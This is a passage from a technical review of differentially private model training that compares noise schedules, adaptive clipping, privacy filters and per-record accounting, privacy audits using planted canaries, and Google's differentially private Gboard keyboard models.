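Dynamic DP-SGD won every comparison on MNIST, lost every one on CIFAR-10 and lost three of four on CIFAR-100. Tuning may explain some of the losses, because Chilukoti and colleagues describe searching for the best clipping bound for plain DP-SGD but not for the dynamic method. The accounting probably favoured the dynamic method, since they calculated its ε with an approximation that they say understates the true value.

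They also criticise earlier dynamic methods for leaking more than plain DP-SGD. They ran no reconstruction attacks, so "leaking more" here means having a larger ε. In their clearest example, they report ε = 9.52 on MNIST for a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that lowers the noise variance by 1% after every epoch. Plain DP-SGD with the same starting noise had ε = 1.

Some increase is inevitable, because a schedule that starts at the same σ and only lowers it must use more of the privacy budget. But most of this increase comes from accounting errors. The formula behind the 9.52 multiplies the privacy loss by the square of the clipping bound, here 50, although the noise already scales with that bound. It also counts one step per epoch instead of 938. The long-run approximation from the section on reconstruction theory gives an ε of about 1.4 for the same schedule. Auto DP-SGD's own budgets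 are not valid guarantees either, because they rest on the same kind of formula and the method sets its noise from private gradients that it never clips to a fixed length.

*Balancing Utility and Privacy* (Jiang, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) presents D2P2-SGD, which divides the starting noise by √k at step k and projects the gradients into fewer dimensions before adding noise. In theory, the schedule stays within the budget and uses only about half of the privacy charge. This is because the privacy theorem sets the starting noise so high that the last step is as noisy as it would be under constant noise, and all earlier steps are noisier.

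The main experiments don't keep the total privacy budget fixed. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training with decreasing noise ended at ε = 2.45, compared with 1.06 for constant noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 2.75 and 0.95. Some of the reported gain in accuracy therefore comes from the larger budget.

Jiang and colleagues compare the methods at equal ε on Fashion-MNIST. Without the projection, decreasing noise was more accurate than constant noise at ε = 2 (70.6% against 52.9%) but less accurate at ε = 1, 4, 6 and 8. The full method, which includes the projection, was the most accurate at all five budgets, with 71% to 79%. But the accuracy of plain DP-SGD, the constant-noise baseline, fell from 69.1% at ε = 1 to 52.9% at ε = 2, and a well-tuned model should not lose accuracy like this when the budget grows. Wei and Liu had reached 83.3% on this dataset with constant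 noise at σ = 6. The comparison is too erratic to show what the decreasing schedule contributes.

### The square-root rule

Instead of assuming that late noise matters most, Biccari and Song calculate how much the noise at each step disturbs the final model. They compare the noisy run with an identical run without noise and measure the average squared distance between the two sets of final weights. They call this the tracking error. If ρₜ is the charge spent on step t, and the effect of noise is roughly linear, the tracking error is

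Σ aₜ/ρₜ.

The coefficient aₜ grows with the square of the learning rate at step t and also depends on whether later steps shrink or magnify a disturbance. Moving a little budget from one step to another helps as long as aₜ/ρₜ² differs between them. The best split makes this quantity equal at every step, so each step's share of the budget is proportional to √aₜ. In the two-step example, the coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the shares should be in the ratio 1 to 2, as the table showed. The exponential schedule of Hong and colleagues follows from the same rule when aₜ grows by a constant factor at each step.

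Under the rule, the best time to spend the budget depends on how the loss curves. Where it curves upward, later steps shrink earlier noise, so the budget should go to the end. Where the loss is nearly flat, the noise neither shrinks nor grows, so an even split is best. Where the loss curves downward, as it does in some directions around a saddle point, later steps magnify earlier noise, so it is better to spend early.

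A change in the learning rate can matter more than any of this. If the rate quadruples halfway through training and nothing else changes, the second half should get 80% of the budget. The noise multiplier is then twice as large before the increase as after it, and the tracking error is 26% lower than with an even split.

Real training is not linear, so Biccari and Song also developed an algorithm that finds a schedule by simulation:

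1. Simulate noisy training runs on public data and compare them with a run without noise.
2. Work backwards from the final weights to find how much a slightly larger charge at each step would reduce the tracking error.
3. Multiply each step's charge by a factor that is larger where extra budget helps more, then rescale the charges to the fixed total.
4. Repeat until the schedule settles, and freeze it before touching the private data.

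Any schedule with the lowest tracking error provably uses the whole budget. Noise at the last step goes straight into the final weights, so spending leftover budget there always reduces this error.

### What the optimised schedules gained

Biccari and Song tested the algorithm on four tasks, with ten repetitions at each budget. The total budgets were ρ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, except in the last task, which used only 0.25 and 0.5. At δ = 10⁻⁵ these correspond to ε of about 3.6, 5.3 and 7.8. The table gives the reduction in tracking error compared with an even split.

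| Task | Learning rate | Optimised schedule | Charges proportional to learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on generated data | Constant | 1.0% to 1.8% | 0% |
| Whole network, Fashion-MNIST | Constant | Less than 0.02% difference | 0% |
| Whole network pretrained on public images, Fashion-MNIST | Raised during training | 27.45% | 27.47% |
| Last part of a network only, Fashion-MNIST | Constant | 4.3% to 7.7% | 0% |

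The only large gain came from the change in learning rate, and in that case a developer could have matched the optimised schedule without simulation by making each step's share of the privacy budget proportional to its learning rate. By the linear formula, an even split would need a total budget of about ρ = 0.34 to match the optimised schedule at ρ = 0.25, which would raise ε from 3.6 to about 4.3.

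The stage of training at which the schedule spent more of the budget varied, as the rule predicts. It spent more towards the end in the plotted logistic regression example, and more at the beginning in the two examples shown from the last task. In those two, a developer who followed the usual advice to decrease the noise during training would have spent more towards the end instead.

On the last task, at ρ = 0.5, schedules from the full simulation had 3.3% less tracking error than simpler exponential schedules with a tuned rate of change. They had 5.1% less than schedules from the linear square-root rule, also a simpler method, but that difference was not statistically significant because results varied too much across the ten repetitions. In one repetition, chosen because the gain was unusually large, the simulated schedule had 32% less error than the linear rule's schedule when both were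 tested on the same public data with full noise, although the linear rule had predicted that its own schedule would do better.

These schedules depend on public data that resemble the private data. When Biccari and Song altered the public sample for the learning-rate task and redesigned the schedule, the 27% gain remained. That was only one alteration, so the result is weak evidence of how well a schedule would work for a hospital whose scans don't resemble any public ones.

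Their budgets also leave out amplification by sampling. When the accounting includes it, lightly noised steps use a disproportionate share of the privacy budget, so the best schedule would be somewhat flatter and the gains smaller, especially where σ is close to 1.

### From tracking error to accuracy

Tracking error is a distance between weights, and two networks with very different weights can still make the same predictions. A small shift in a direction where the loss is steep can increase the loss more than a large shift where it is flat. The comparison run also clips its gradients, so tracking error does not reflect the accuracy lost to clipping.

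For the task with the raised learning rate, Biccari and Song also measured test accuracy, with 256 noisy runs for each repetition. At the smallest budget, the optimised schedule raised accuracy by 0.82 points, from 68.61% to 69.43%. Charges proportional to the learning rate did almost as well. Accuracy also improved at the two larger budgets, and the gains remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

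At each budget, the schedule closed about a third of the accuracy gap between even spending and training without noise. At the smallest budget, that gap was only about 2.5 points, so no schedule could have gained more than that by removing noise. The remaining gap to a good Fashion-MNIST classifier comes from the model and its training.

### What happens to gradient leakage

In *Model Cloaking against Gradient Leakage*, Wei, Chow and colleagues (2023) use reconstruction attacks to choose the noise level. Their method, ModelCloak, is for federated training in which each client clips its update and adds noise before sending it. They tried 30 combinations of σ and clipping bound C on each of three datasets, attacked 100 images per combination, and kept the most accurate combination for which every attack failed. For MNIST this was σ = 5 and C = 2, which gave 93.6% accuracy, compared with 98.4%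 without noise.

Their results show that ε and the attack's success can change independently. The total noise size, σC, is always 4 in the table.

| Setting | ε on MNIST | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, C = 4 | 7.9 | 47% | 17% | 95.2% | 64.7% |
| σ = 2, C = 2 | 2.6 | 46% | 16% | 95.2% | 64.4% |
| σ = 4, C = 1 | 1.1 | 43% | 15% | 95.1% | 63.6% |

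The privacy budget depends on σ, but the attack's success depended almost entirely on σC. This would happen if most of the attacked gradients were already shorter than C, because lowering C would then reduce the noise without shortening the gradients. With σ = 5 on MNIST, reducing C from 2 to 0.5 raised the attack's success from 0% to 65%, although ε stayed at 0.84. Schedules that lower C during training carry the same risk.

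The success rates warrant the same caution as those in the 2021 study. An attack counted as successful if the mean squared error was at most 1.4, twice that study's already loose threshold. Blind guesses must succeed at least 57% of the time for a 65% success rate at σ = 5 to be possible under the Gaussian bound for a single step.

ModelCloak's changing noise keeps σ fixed and scales the noise to the client's largest current gradient norm. Replacing fixed noise with changing noise raised accuracy from 93.6% to 95.1% on MNIST, from 61.3% to 62.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.9% to 63.5% on LFW. The stated ε is invalid for the same reason as with Wei and Liu's batch maximum.

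Wei and colleagues report no attack results for this version. They infer its safety from a formula in which the distance between the original and the reconstruction is at least σ times the square root of the number of gradient entries. The formula cannot be right as it stands. For σ = 1 and only 1,000 entries, the distance would be at least 31.6, but two MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can differ by at most 28. By this formula no reconstruction could succeed, yet their own attack succeeded 82% of the time at σ = 1 and C = 1.

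Their measurements with fixed noise do illustrate how much protection a decreasing noise schedule could give up later in training. On MNIST with C = 2, the attack succeeded 0% of the time at σ = 6, 12% at σ = 4 and 28% at σ = 3. Ignoring the effect of sampling, a run at σ = 4 throughout uses the same total privacy budget as one at σ = 6 for the first half and 3.2 for the second. With the decreasing schedule, this attack would fail in the first half. If later gradients were as easy to attack as those of the first round, its success rate in the second half would be about 25%, compared with 12% at constant noise.

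Later gradients are usually shorter, which may offset the lower σ for records that the model has learned. ModelCloak tests attacks with fixed noise only in the first round, so its results cannot show which effect is larger.

A developer who fears that someone may intercept a single update has a reason to keep the noise constant, because any other schedule with the same total budget adds less noise than the constant schedule does in at least one step. If the only concern is observers of the whole run, the developer can choose the schedule for accuracy alone, and giving each step a share of the budget proportional to its learning rate is an easy first choice.

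## Letting the data set the noise or the total during training

A developer who fixes the noise schedule before training has to guess how large the gradients will be and how many steps the model will need. The developer could estimate both from the private data, but a setting computed directly from the data can expose a record, as Wei and Liu's batch maximum did. The developer therefore has to add noise to any statistic used to choose the setting and count the privacy loss from releasing it against the budget.

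Biccari and Song prove that the privacy losses from choosing a noise schedule and from training with it add up. With a total of ρ = 0.25, using 0.02 to choose the schedule leaves 0.23 for training, which raises the noise at every step by about 4%. The choice improves accuracy overall only if the schedule gains more than the extra noise takes away.

### Steering the clipping bound

The clipping bound C is the setting that uses the least privacy budget to adapt, because choosing it well requires only a rough idea of how long the gradients are. One person's data barely changes a summary of gradient lengths across a whole batch, so the summary is still useful after a lot of noise is added.

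van der Veen, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy*, estimated the average gradient length in each layer of a small image network, with noise, and set C for the next batch to 1.1 times that estimate. To stay within the same budget of ε = 20, they raised the noise multiplier for the gradients from 0.7225 to 0.725.

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, use even less information. In their federated method, each client sends its clipped update and one bit, which is 1 if the update was no longer than C before clipping. To keep C near the median length, the server does the following in each round:

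1. Add up the bits and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one-twentieth of the expected number of clients.
2. Divide by the expected number of clients to get b, the noisy share of updates that fit within C.
3. Set C ← C · exp(−0.2(b − 0.5)) for the next round.

If 70% of updates fit within the bound C, C shrinks by about 4% that round. If none fit, C grows by about 10%, so a bound that starts ten times too low reaches the right level within about 25 rounds.

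The accounting treats the bit as one more coordinate of the update. Let σ_g be the noise multiplier for the updates and σ_b the standard deviation of the noise in the count. Releasing both has the same charge as a single release with noise multiplier σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ_g² + 1/(2σ_b)².

The factor of 2 comes from recoding the bits as −½ and +½, which halves the maximum effect one client can have on the count. With σ = 1 and 100 clients per round, σ_b is 5, so the count uses 1% of the charge and σ_g rises to 1.005. At σ = 6, the count would use 36% of the charge, so a strict budget requires larger batches or a noisier count. With σ = 6 and batches of 600, as in the worked accounting example, the share is again 1%.

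Andrew and colleagues found that, on five of six federated tasks, clipping at the median update length did about as well as the best fixed bound from a search. On the sixth, it scored 51.5% against the fixed bound's 56.1%, because that task needs unusually severe clipping. The main benefit of using the median is avoiding the search, since update lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the tasks. These experiments used noise multipliers of at most 0.1, which is too low for meaningful privacy. The researchers estimate that similar accuracy would be possible at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁹ with a million clients, 570 to 8,550 of them in each round.

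Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DC-SGD*, a different team from Wei and Liu's, use a noisy histogram of gradient lengths with 20 bins. Each example falls into one bin, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 per bin uses 4% of the charge at σ = 1. One version, DC-SGD-P, clips at a chosen percentile. The other, DC-SGD-E, picks the C that minimises an estimate of the squared error in one gradient,

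σ²C²d/B² + the average of max(‖g‖ − C, 0)²,

where d is the number of weights and B the batch size. The first term is the noise, which grows with C, and the second is the error from clipping, which shrinks. The formula considers each example separately, so it ignores that clipping errors can partly cancel across a batch.

*DP-MacAdam* (Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut, 2026) adapts the clipping to running averages of gradients that already contain noise. This uses no extra privacy budget because it is post-processing. The method still needs tuning, because it requires limits on the estimated variance, and these differ by several orders of magnitude between the paper's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments.

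| Method | Extra noise in the gradients | Data | Accuracy, fixed C | Accuracy, adaptive C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Veen and colleagues | 0.3% | CIFAR-10, ε = 20 | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Andrew and colleagues | 0.5% at σ = 1 | CIFAR-100, σ = 0.03 | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| DC-SGD-E | 2% at σ = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| DP-MacAdam | None | CIFAR-10, ε = 2.45 | 54.6% | 55.6% |

The networks differ between rows, so accuracies are comparable only within a row. The first three rows use fixed bounds chosen by a search, while the last uses C = 1 without a search. At ε = 0.66, DP-MacAdam reached 48.5% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the fixed bound, perhaps because the gradients were too noisy to guide it well.

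Clipping at a fixed quantile shortens the same fraction of gradients throughout training (half of them, at the median), even when the model is close to a minimum. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the resulting error never disappears, and proposes changing the quantile over time. In private training, a higher quantile reduces this error but adds noise.

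The data can also guide which examples enter a batch. *DPIS* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) samples examples in proportion to the length of their gradients and adds noise to the extra statistics this requires.

### Deciding when to stop

The clipping methods above keep the noise multiplier σ fixed, so the developer can calculate the total privacy loss before training. This loss is harder to calculate if the developer stops early or changes σ in response to results. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, point out that ordinary composition theorems let earlier results determine what to compute next, but require the number of steps and the privacy parameters of each step to be fixed in advance.

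Suppose a developer trains until a noisy accuracy score reaches 90%. This might take 1,000 steps on one dataset and never happen on another, so no finite ε covers the procedure. Rogers and colleagues prove that if training stops after 1,000 steps, calculating ε as if that number had been planned is valid for simple composition but not for advanced composition.

Advanced composition relies on privacy losses from different steps partly cancelling, so the running total behaves like a random walk. The theorem shows that the total is unlikely to be above a certain level at one step chosen in advance. Over a long run, however, the total has many chances to rise above that level temporarily, and a stopping rule that depends on the results may end training at one of those moments.

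Rogers and colleagues define two tools for this situation. A privacy filter halts before any step that would exceed a preset total. A privacy odometer needs no preset total and gives an upper limit on the privacy loss so far after each step. With high probability, all of these limits hold at once. Rogers and colleagues prove that odometers must sometimes be looser than filters, though only by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset.

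Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, found a very simple filter. Rényi costs just add up, even if each one depends on earlier results. For full-batch Gaussian steps, the developer may choose every σₜ after seeing all previous noisy gradients, as long as

Σ 1/(2σₜ²) ≤ ρ.

For example, a developer with a total of ρ = 0.25 might plan 100 steps at σ = 14.1, each using 0.0025. After 60 steps, the model seems, based on the noisy gradients, to be close to a minimum and to need more precise updates. The remaining 0.10 is enough for ten steps at σ = 7.1.

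The proof multiplies a power of the likelihood ratio, which measures what the observer has learned so far, by a factor that shrinks as the privacy budget is used. The product never increases on average at any step, whatever noise the developer picks, so no stopping rule can increase its average.

Random sampling complicates filters slightly, because a filter needs a limit for at least one Rényi order before training starts, whereas an ordinary accountant can try many orders at the end and report the lowest ε.

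Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, extended the filter to steps described only by ε and δ. The extended filter matches advanced composition, including the constants. A developer who sets the total in advance can therefore adapt the noise and the number of steps with almost no extra privacy loss. Their odometers are just as tight at one point chosen in advance and slightly looser elsewhere.

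When training under a filter ends early, the guarantee is still the preset total, and reporting a smaller figure requires an odometer. But the developer can use the remaining budget to train another model on the same data under the same filter.

### A separate account for each person

Standard accounting charges everyone as if their gradient had length C at every step. Feldman and Zrnic instead charge each record according to its actual effect. In a full-batch step, a record whose clipped gradient has length c uses

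c² / (2σ²C²),

so a gradient of half the maximum length uses a quarter of the usual charge. Once a record's own total would exceed the limit, training continues without it.

With σ = 10 and a limit of ρ = 0.5, a record whose gradient always has length C drops out after 100 steps. A record whose gradient has length C for 50 steps and C/2 afterwards has used 0.3125 by step 100 and can stay for another 150 steps.

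Feldman and Zrnic prove that the whole procedure still satisfies the preset limit for every possible record. Whether a record is still active depends only on that record and the noisy results so far. Removing one record therefore doesn't directly change which others are active, and any indirect effect comes through noisy results that the accounting already covers. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the same filter to boosted decision trees and continues training with the records that have budget left.

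An individual's total must stay secret because it depends on that person's data. Feldman and Zrnic warn that a low individual figure is not a privacy guarantee on its own. The method may also reduce accuracy for unusual people. Their gradients tend to stay large, so their records drop out first, even though the model often still has the most to learn from them.

Adaptive clipping reduces the benefit of individual accounting. If the clipping threshold C follows the median gradient length down, about half of the records have gradients clipped to length C at every step and incur the full privacy loss for that step. A developer can use a short gradient either to justify less noise or to keep the record in training for longer, but cannot use the same reduction in privacy loss for both.

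### Fixing the accuracy and letting ε vary

Some developers need a certain accuracy for a product and want the strongest privacy compatible with it. *Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes two unsatisfactory ways to choose ε. One is to calculate it from theoretical accuracy guarantees, but these cover the worst case, so the resulting ε is usually far larger than necessary. The other is to try one value after another on the private data, but each attempt uses more of the privacy budget.

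Their alternative starts with a very noisy result and removes noise until the accuracy is high enough. It correlates the noise so that each version equals the next, less noisy one plus additional noise. The noisier versions then reveal nothing beyond what the least noisy one does. If a developer looks at versions with ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the total ε is 0.8, compared with 1.5 if the noise were independent.

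Checking accuracy on private data also reveals information. Ligett and colleagues add noise to both the accuracy score and the target, and release only whether the score has passed the target. The privacy loss from these checks adds to the loss from the final version.

*Brownian Noise Reduction* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) develops a Gaussian version. It simulates a random walk that starts at the exact result, and the developer views a late, noisy point first, then earlier, less noisy ones. Checking accuracy on private data at most doubles the privacy loss. The developer can choose each noise level after seeing the previous results, and the chance that the privacy bound fails does not grow with the number of results viewed.

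This flexibility increases ε by an amount that is easy to calculate from one of their formulas. Suppose a developer expects to stop at σ = 5 and tunes the bound for that level, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The table compares the resulting ε with the ε from fixing the same noise in advance, assuming that accuracy checks use only public data.

| Noise multiplier at the end | ε after the fact | ε if fixed in advance |
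|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 2.48 | 2.00 |

Ending at half or twice the expected noise makes ε about 25% larger than it would have been with perfect foresight.

These methods provide an "ex-post" guarantee, which limits how much the output actually produced reveals. For an ε of 0.98, that output is at most e^0.98, or about 2.7, times as likely with a person's record as without it, except with small probability. This is as informative as an ordinary guarantee for judging what an observer has learned. But ε depends on the data, so nobody can tell people beforehand what it will be. If the data are difficult, the method may remove nearly all the noise before reaching its target.

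Noise reduction also requires adding noise to a quantity with limited sensitivity, such as the solution of a regularised regression. In DP-SGD, the noise from each step affects all later gradients, so a developer can't subtract it from the finished weights. For neural networks, the nearest equivalents are to continue training under an odometer or to start again with a larger ε. In both cases, the privacy loss from the earlier, noisier attempts still counts toward the total.

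### What tuning costs

Choosing settings by comparing models trained on private data also lets the data influence training. Wei, Li and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by requiring all trial runs together to stay within the total budget. They trained ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00002. The table gives test accuracy without counting tuning toward the budget and with two ways of counting it.

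| Method | Settings tried | Tuning not counted | Charges added up | Random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with constant C | 10 | 43.7% | 33.3% | 24.4% |
| DC-SGD-P | 9 | 43.7% | 33.8% | 24.1% |
| Andrew and colleagues' method | 45 | 44.2% | 25.7% | 23.2% |
| Preset decreasing C | 90 | 44.5% | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| DC-SGD-E | 1 | 44.1% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

When tuning runs don't count toward the privacy budget, all five methods are within a percentage point of each other, and the one with the most settings to tune does best. When they do count, that method does worst, and DC-SGD-E leads by at least ten points because it needs only one run.

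Liu and Talwar proposed random stopping in 2018. The developer trains with randomly chosen settings, stops after a random number of runs and releases only the best model. Under their theorem, the total ε is roughly three times that of a single run, regardless of the number of settings. The method did badly here because the theorem also requires a tiny δ for each run. With ten settings and the parameters that Wei, Li and colleagues used, that δ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which requires much more noise.

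The comparison exaggerates the advantage of DC-SGD-E. Andrew and colleagues recommend clipping at the median with a fixed update rate, which would need one run instead of 45. A developer could also use ordinary DP-SGD with a standard value of C. All the accuracies are well below the 65.9% that De and colleagues reached at the same ε without public data. Still, the table shows that a method that needs no tuning can beat a slightly better one that needs a search.

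Developers can avoid much of this by tuning on other data. Andrew and colleagues suggest finding the learning rates on similar public data with adaptive clipping on. van der Veen and colleagues recommend starting from settings that worked on a similar public benchmark. They also test the noise level by training on images of random noise with random labels. A network that learns these labels must be memorising individual examples, so its training needs more noise. Their private network failed to learn the labels even at ε = 20, which is a weak privacy guarantee, so passing this test does not prove strong privacy.

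### Why fix the total in advance?

Developers can promise people a privacy limit when asking for their data only if they set the limit beforehand. A hospital can tell patients that ε will not exceed 3, and patients can use that to decide whether to share their data. Under an accuracy-first method, the hospital could tell them the value of ε only after training, when they can no longer withdraw.

A preset total also makes results easier to compare. If two training methods have the same ε, δ and definition of a record, they must meet the same privacy standard, so the more accurate one makes better use of the budget. An ε determined after training partly reflects how difficult the data were. A preset total also helps auditors, who compare the success of attacks with a stated limit. If that limit changes with the output, they have no single figure to test.

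The main argument against a preset total is that the developer may choose badly. A budget that is too small produces a useless model, and one that is too large exposes people more than the task requires. Filters solve part of this problem by letting the developer adapt the noise, the clipping bound and the number of steps within the limit. An accuracy-first method can also have a maximum ε, at which it stops even if the model has not reached its accuracy target. The developer can promise this maximum as an ordinary guarantee before collecting any data.

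## Audits and deployed systems: the budgets in use and the leakage measured

Patients and phone users can rarely check a promise about ε, because it rests on a proof and on code they never see. An auditor can test the promise by attacking the training procedure. The auditor trains models with and without a chosen record, guesses from each model whether the record was there, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow such good guesses. This value is a lower limit on ε, whereas the proof gives an upper limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the proof or the code is wrong.

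### From guesses to a lower bound

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a method called backpropagation clipping. Its open-source code trained an MNIST classifier to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, far better than any earlier result. The audit went as follows:

1. Take a test image, give it the wrong label and add a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Auditors call such a planted example a canary.
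2. Train 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus the canary.
3. Measure each model's loss on the canary. If the loss is below 2.64, guess that the canary was in the training data.

The attack detected the canary in 4,922 of the models trained with it, a true positive rate of 4.922%. It raised a false alarm for 174 of the models trained without it, a false positive rate of 0.174%. Differential privacy requires that

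(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ≤ e^ε.

The true positive rate is 28.3 times the false positive rate, so ε would have to be at least ln 28.3, or 3.34. Chance could have inflated this ratio, so the auditors recalculated it with cautious limits for both rates. They were almost certain that the true positive rate was above 4.491% and the false positive rate below 0.274%. These limits give a ratio of 16.4 and a lower bound on ε of 2.79, which is still 13 times the claimed value.

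The audit depends on the ratio of detections to false alarms, so an attack that misses 95% of the canaries can still reveal leakage. At ε = 0.21, an attack with 174 false alarms should detect the canary only about 216 times.

Some newer audits assume that the outputs with and without the canary are as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with different means, which is approximately true for DP-SGD. Under that assumption, the same conservative bounds would give an ε of at least 4.8.

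The number of trained models also limits what an audit can establish. If an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it, the simple ratio gives a lower bound on ε of only 5.6 at 95% confidence.

### An error by a factor of 4,096

Backpropagation clipping limits the length of each example's input to a layer to C₁ and the length of the error signal that flows back through the layer to C₂. One example can therefore change that layer's gradient by at most C₁C₂. The loss function in the code averaged over the batch, which divided every error signal by the batch size, 4,096, before clipping. The code then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 as well, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed.

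The privacy loss depends on the inverse square of the noise, so the mistake raised the worst-case loss by a factor of about 17 million. The audit's figure of 2.79 proves there was an error but does not show its size. The developers acknowledged the error and increased the noise, which lowers the accuracy considerably.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other software. Wei and Liu's pseudocode contains a related confusion between sums and averages, although that error would add too much noise. A simple check can catch the mistake without training any models. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B examples cannot be longer than B·s. The faulty code failed this check. A smaller audit of 1,000 models, taking about eight hours on one graphics card, would still have refuted the claim with 99% confidence.

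Passing an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. In *DP-Auditorium*, Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023) present a library that automatically searches for datasets on which a procedure breaks its privacy guarantee, and they stress that finding none does not confirm the guarantee. They mention researchers who described models trained without differential privacy as private with an ε of 0.001.

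### What the auditor can see

The gap between an audit's estimate and the proven ε depends on the auditor's access. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes three settings. In the white-box setting, the auditor sees every intermediate model. In the hidden-state setting, the auditor sees only the final model but can interfere with the inputs during training. In the black-box setting, the auditor plants canaries before training and then only observes how the final model responds to them.

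Jayaraman and Evans ran the first audit of DP-SGD in 2019 and found a large gap between measured leakage and the proven limit, ε. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues closed this gap for their strongest attacker, who sees the whole training run and chooses a worst-case dataset. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits now come within about 30% of the proven ε in many settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model.

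Those final-model results require unusual conditions. In one from 2024, the auditor plants an ordinary image but also chooses the network's starting weights to make that image as easy to detect as possible. Without such conditions, measured bounds usually remain well below the proven ones.

The standard calculation only slightly overstates the worst-case leakage to an observer who sees the whole training run. If a developer's server stores every noisy update, ε = 8 is roughly the true worst case for someone with access to those updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that proofs include the intermediate models because the theory for the final model alone is limited. Someone who downloads only the finished model may learn much less, but developers can't assume a fixed reduction in ε, because near-tight audits show that for some starting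 weights the final model can leak almost as much as the whole run.

Modi and colleagues propose a filter to lower the audited ε. It scores each example by how the current private model responds to it and leaves out the most unusual ones. They prove that datasets differing in one record still differ in one record after filtering, so the proven ε does not change. With the filter, known audits that plant images and use only the final model measured an ε near zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

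The researchers suggest that either the true leakage is much lower than the proof allows or current audits miss some of it. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the filter removes mislabelled and atypical images, which are what auditors usually plant. The result therefore provides little evidence about leakage from the records that remain.

### Lower bounds that were too high

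An audit can produce a wrong bound even when its attack is correct. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several loss thresholds and report whichever gives the highest ε. A 95% confidence level allows a 5% chance of error for one threshold chosen in advance. Trying 20 thresholds gives 20 chances of error, although these are not independent because all the thresholds are tested on the same models.

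Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated published audits and found that the uncorrected bounds exceeded the proven ε up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower. The problem had gone unnoticed because most audits give bounds so far below the proven ε that an inflated figure still looks plausible.

An auditor can easily correct for this in two ways. The first is to choose the threshold on one set of models and measure ε on another. Tramèr and colleagues did this, choosing the threshold on 2,000 models that they then discarded. The second is to require more confidence for each threshold. With 20 thresholds, for example, the auditor would need 99.75% confidence for each to reach 95% overall. These corrections weaken some of the evidence that DP-SGD's proven ε is nearly exact, but they do not affect the case of backpropagation clipping.

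### Google's keyboard models

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning to train the small language models that suggest the next word. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why ordinary DP-SGD does not suit this setting. Phones take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection, so the server cannot sample them uniformly at random, and the privacy proof cannot use amplification by sampling.

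Google instead uses DP-FTRL, an algorithm that correlates the noise between rounds. The basic version adds noise to partial sums over blocks of rounds and combines these into running totals. Any total over up to 2,000 rounds needs at most 11 blocks. If each phone takes part once, the noise in a total is at most about 11 times that of a single release with the same privacy, compared with 45 times if every round had independent noise.

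When phones take part more than once, the privacy guarantee also depends on how often each phone participates and how many rounds pass between its turns. A timer on each phone enforces a minimum wait. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, the wait can be at most 153 rounds if all phones take equal turns, which makes strong privacy hard to achieve for languages with few users.

Large populations also help by allowing more phones per training round. On more than three language tasks, models trained with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7 were about as accurate as models trained with 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54, or slightly more accurate. The noise per phone was the same, but the higher multiplier gives far stronger privacy.

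By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 on-device language models trained with differential privacy. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports budgets from ε = 0.994 to ε = 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These budgets cover all of a user's training data rather than a single message. The Brazilian Portuguese model has the strongest guarantee, ε = 0.994. More than 12,000 phones took part in each round of its training, and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

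For Spanish in Spain, ε fell from 8.9 in 2022 to 5.37 and then to 3.42. The second drop came only from a better pattern of correlated noise, with no additional phones per round. It was a larger reduction than the best preset noise schedule achieved in the experiments described earlier, although the tasks are very different.

Each of these budgets covers only one model, so someone whose phone contributed to all three Spanish versions would have a combined ε of about 12 by the zCDP formula.

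Xu and Zhang report the effect on quality only in general terms. In live tests, the private models either did significantly better than the older non-neural models or were comparable to earlier language models without differential privacy.

### What secure aggregation hides

The server adds the noise to Gboard's models, so the published ε does not cover an update on its way to the server. Secure aggregation provides part of the missing protection. In the original protocol, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each upload then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server sums the uploads.

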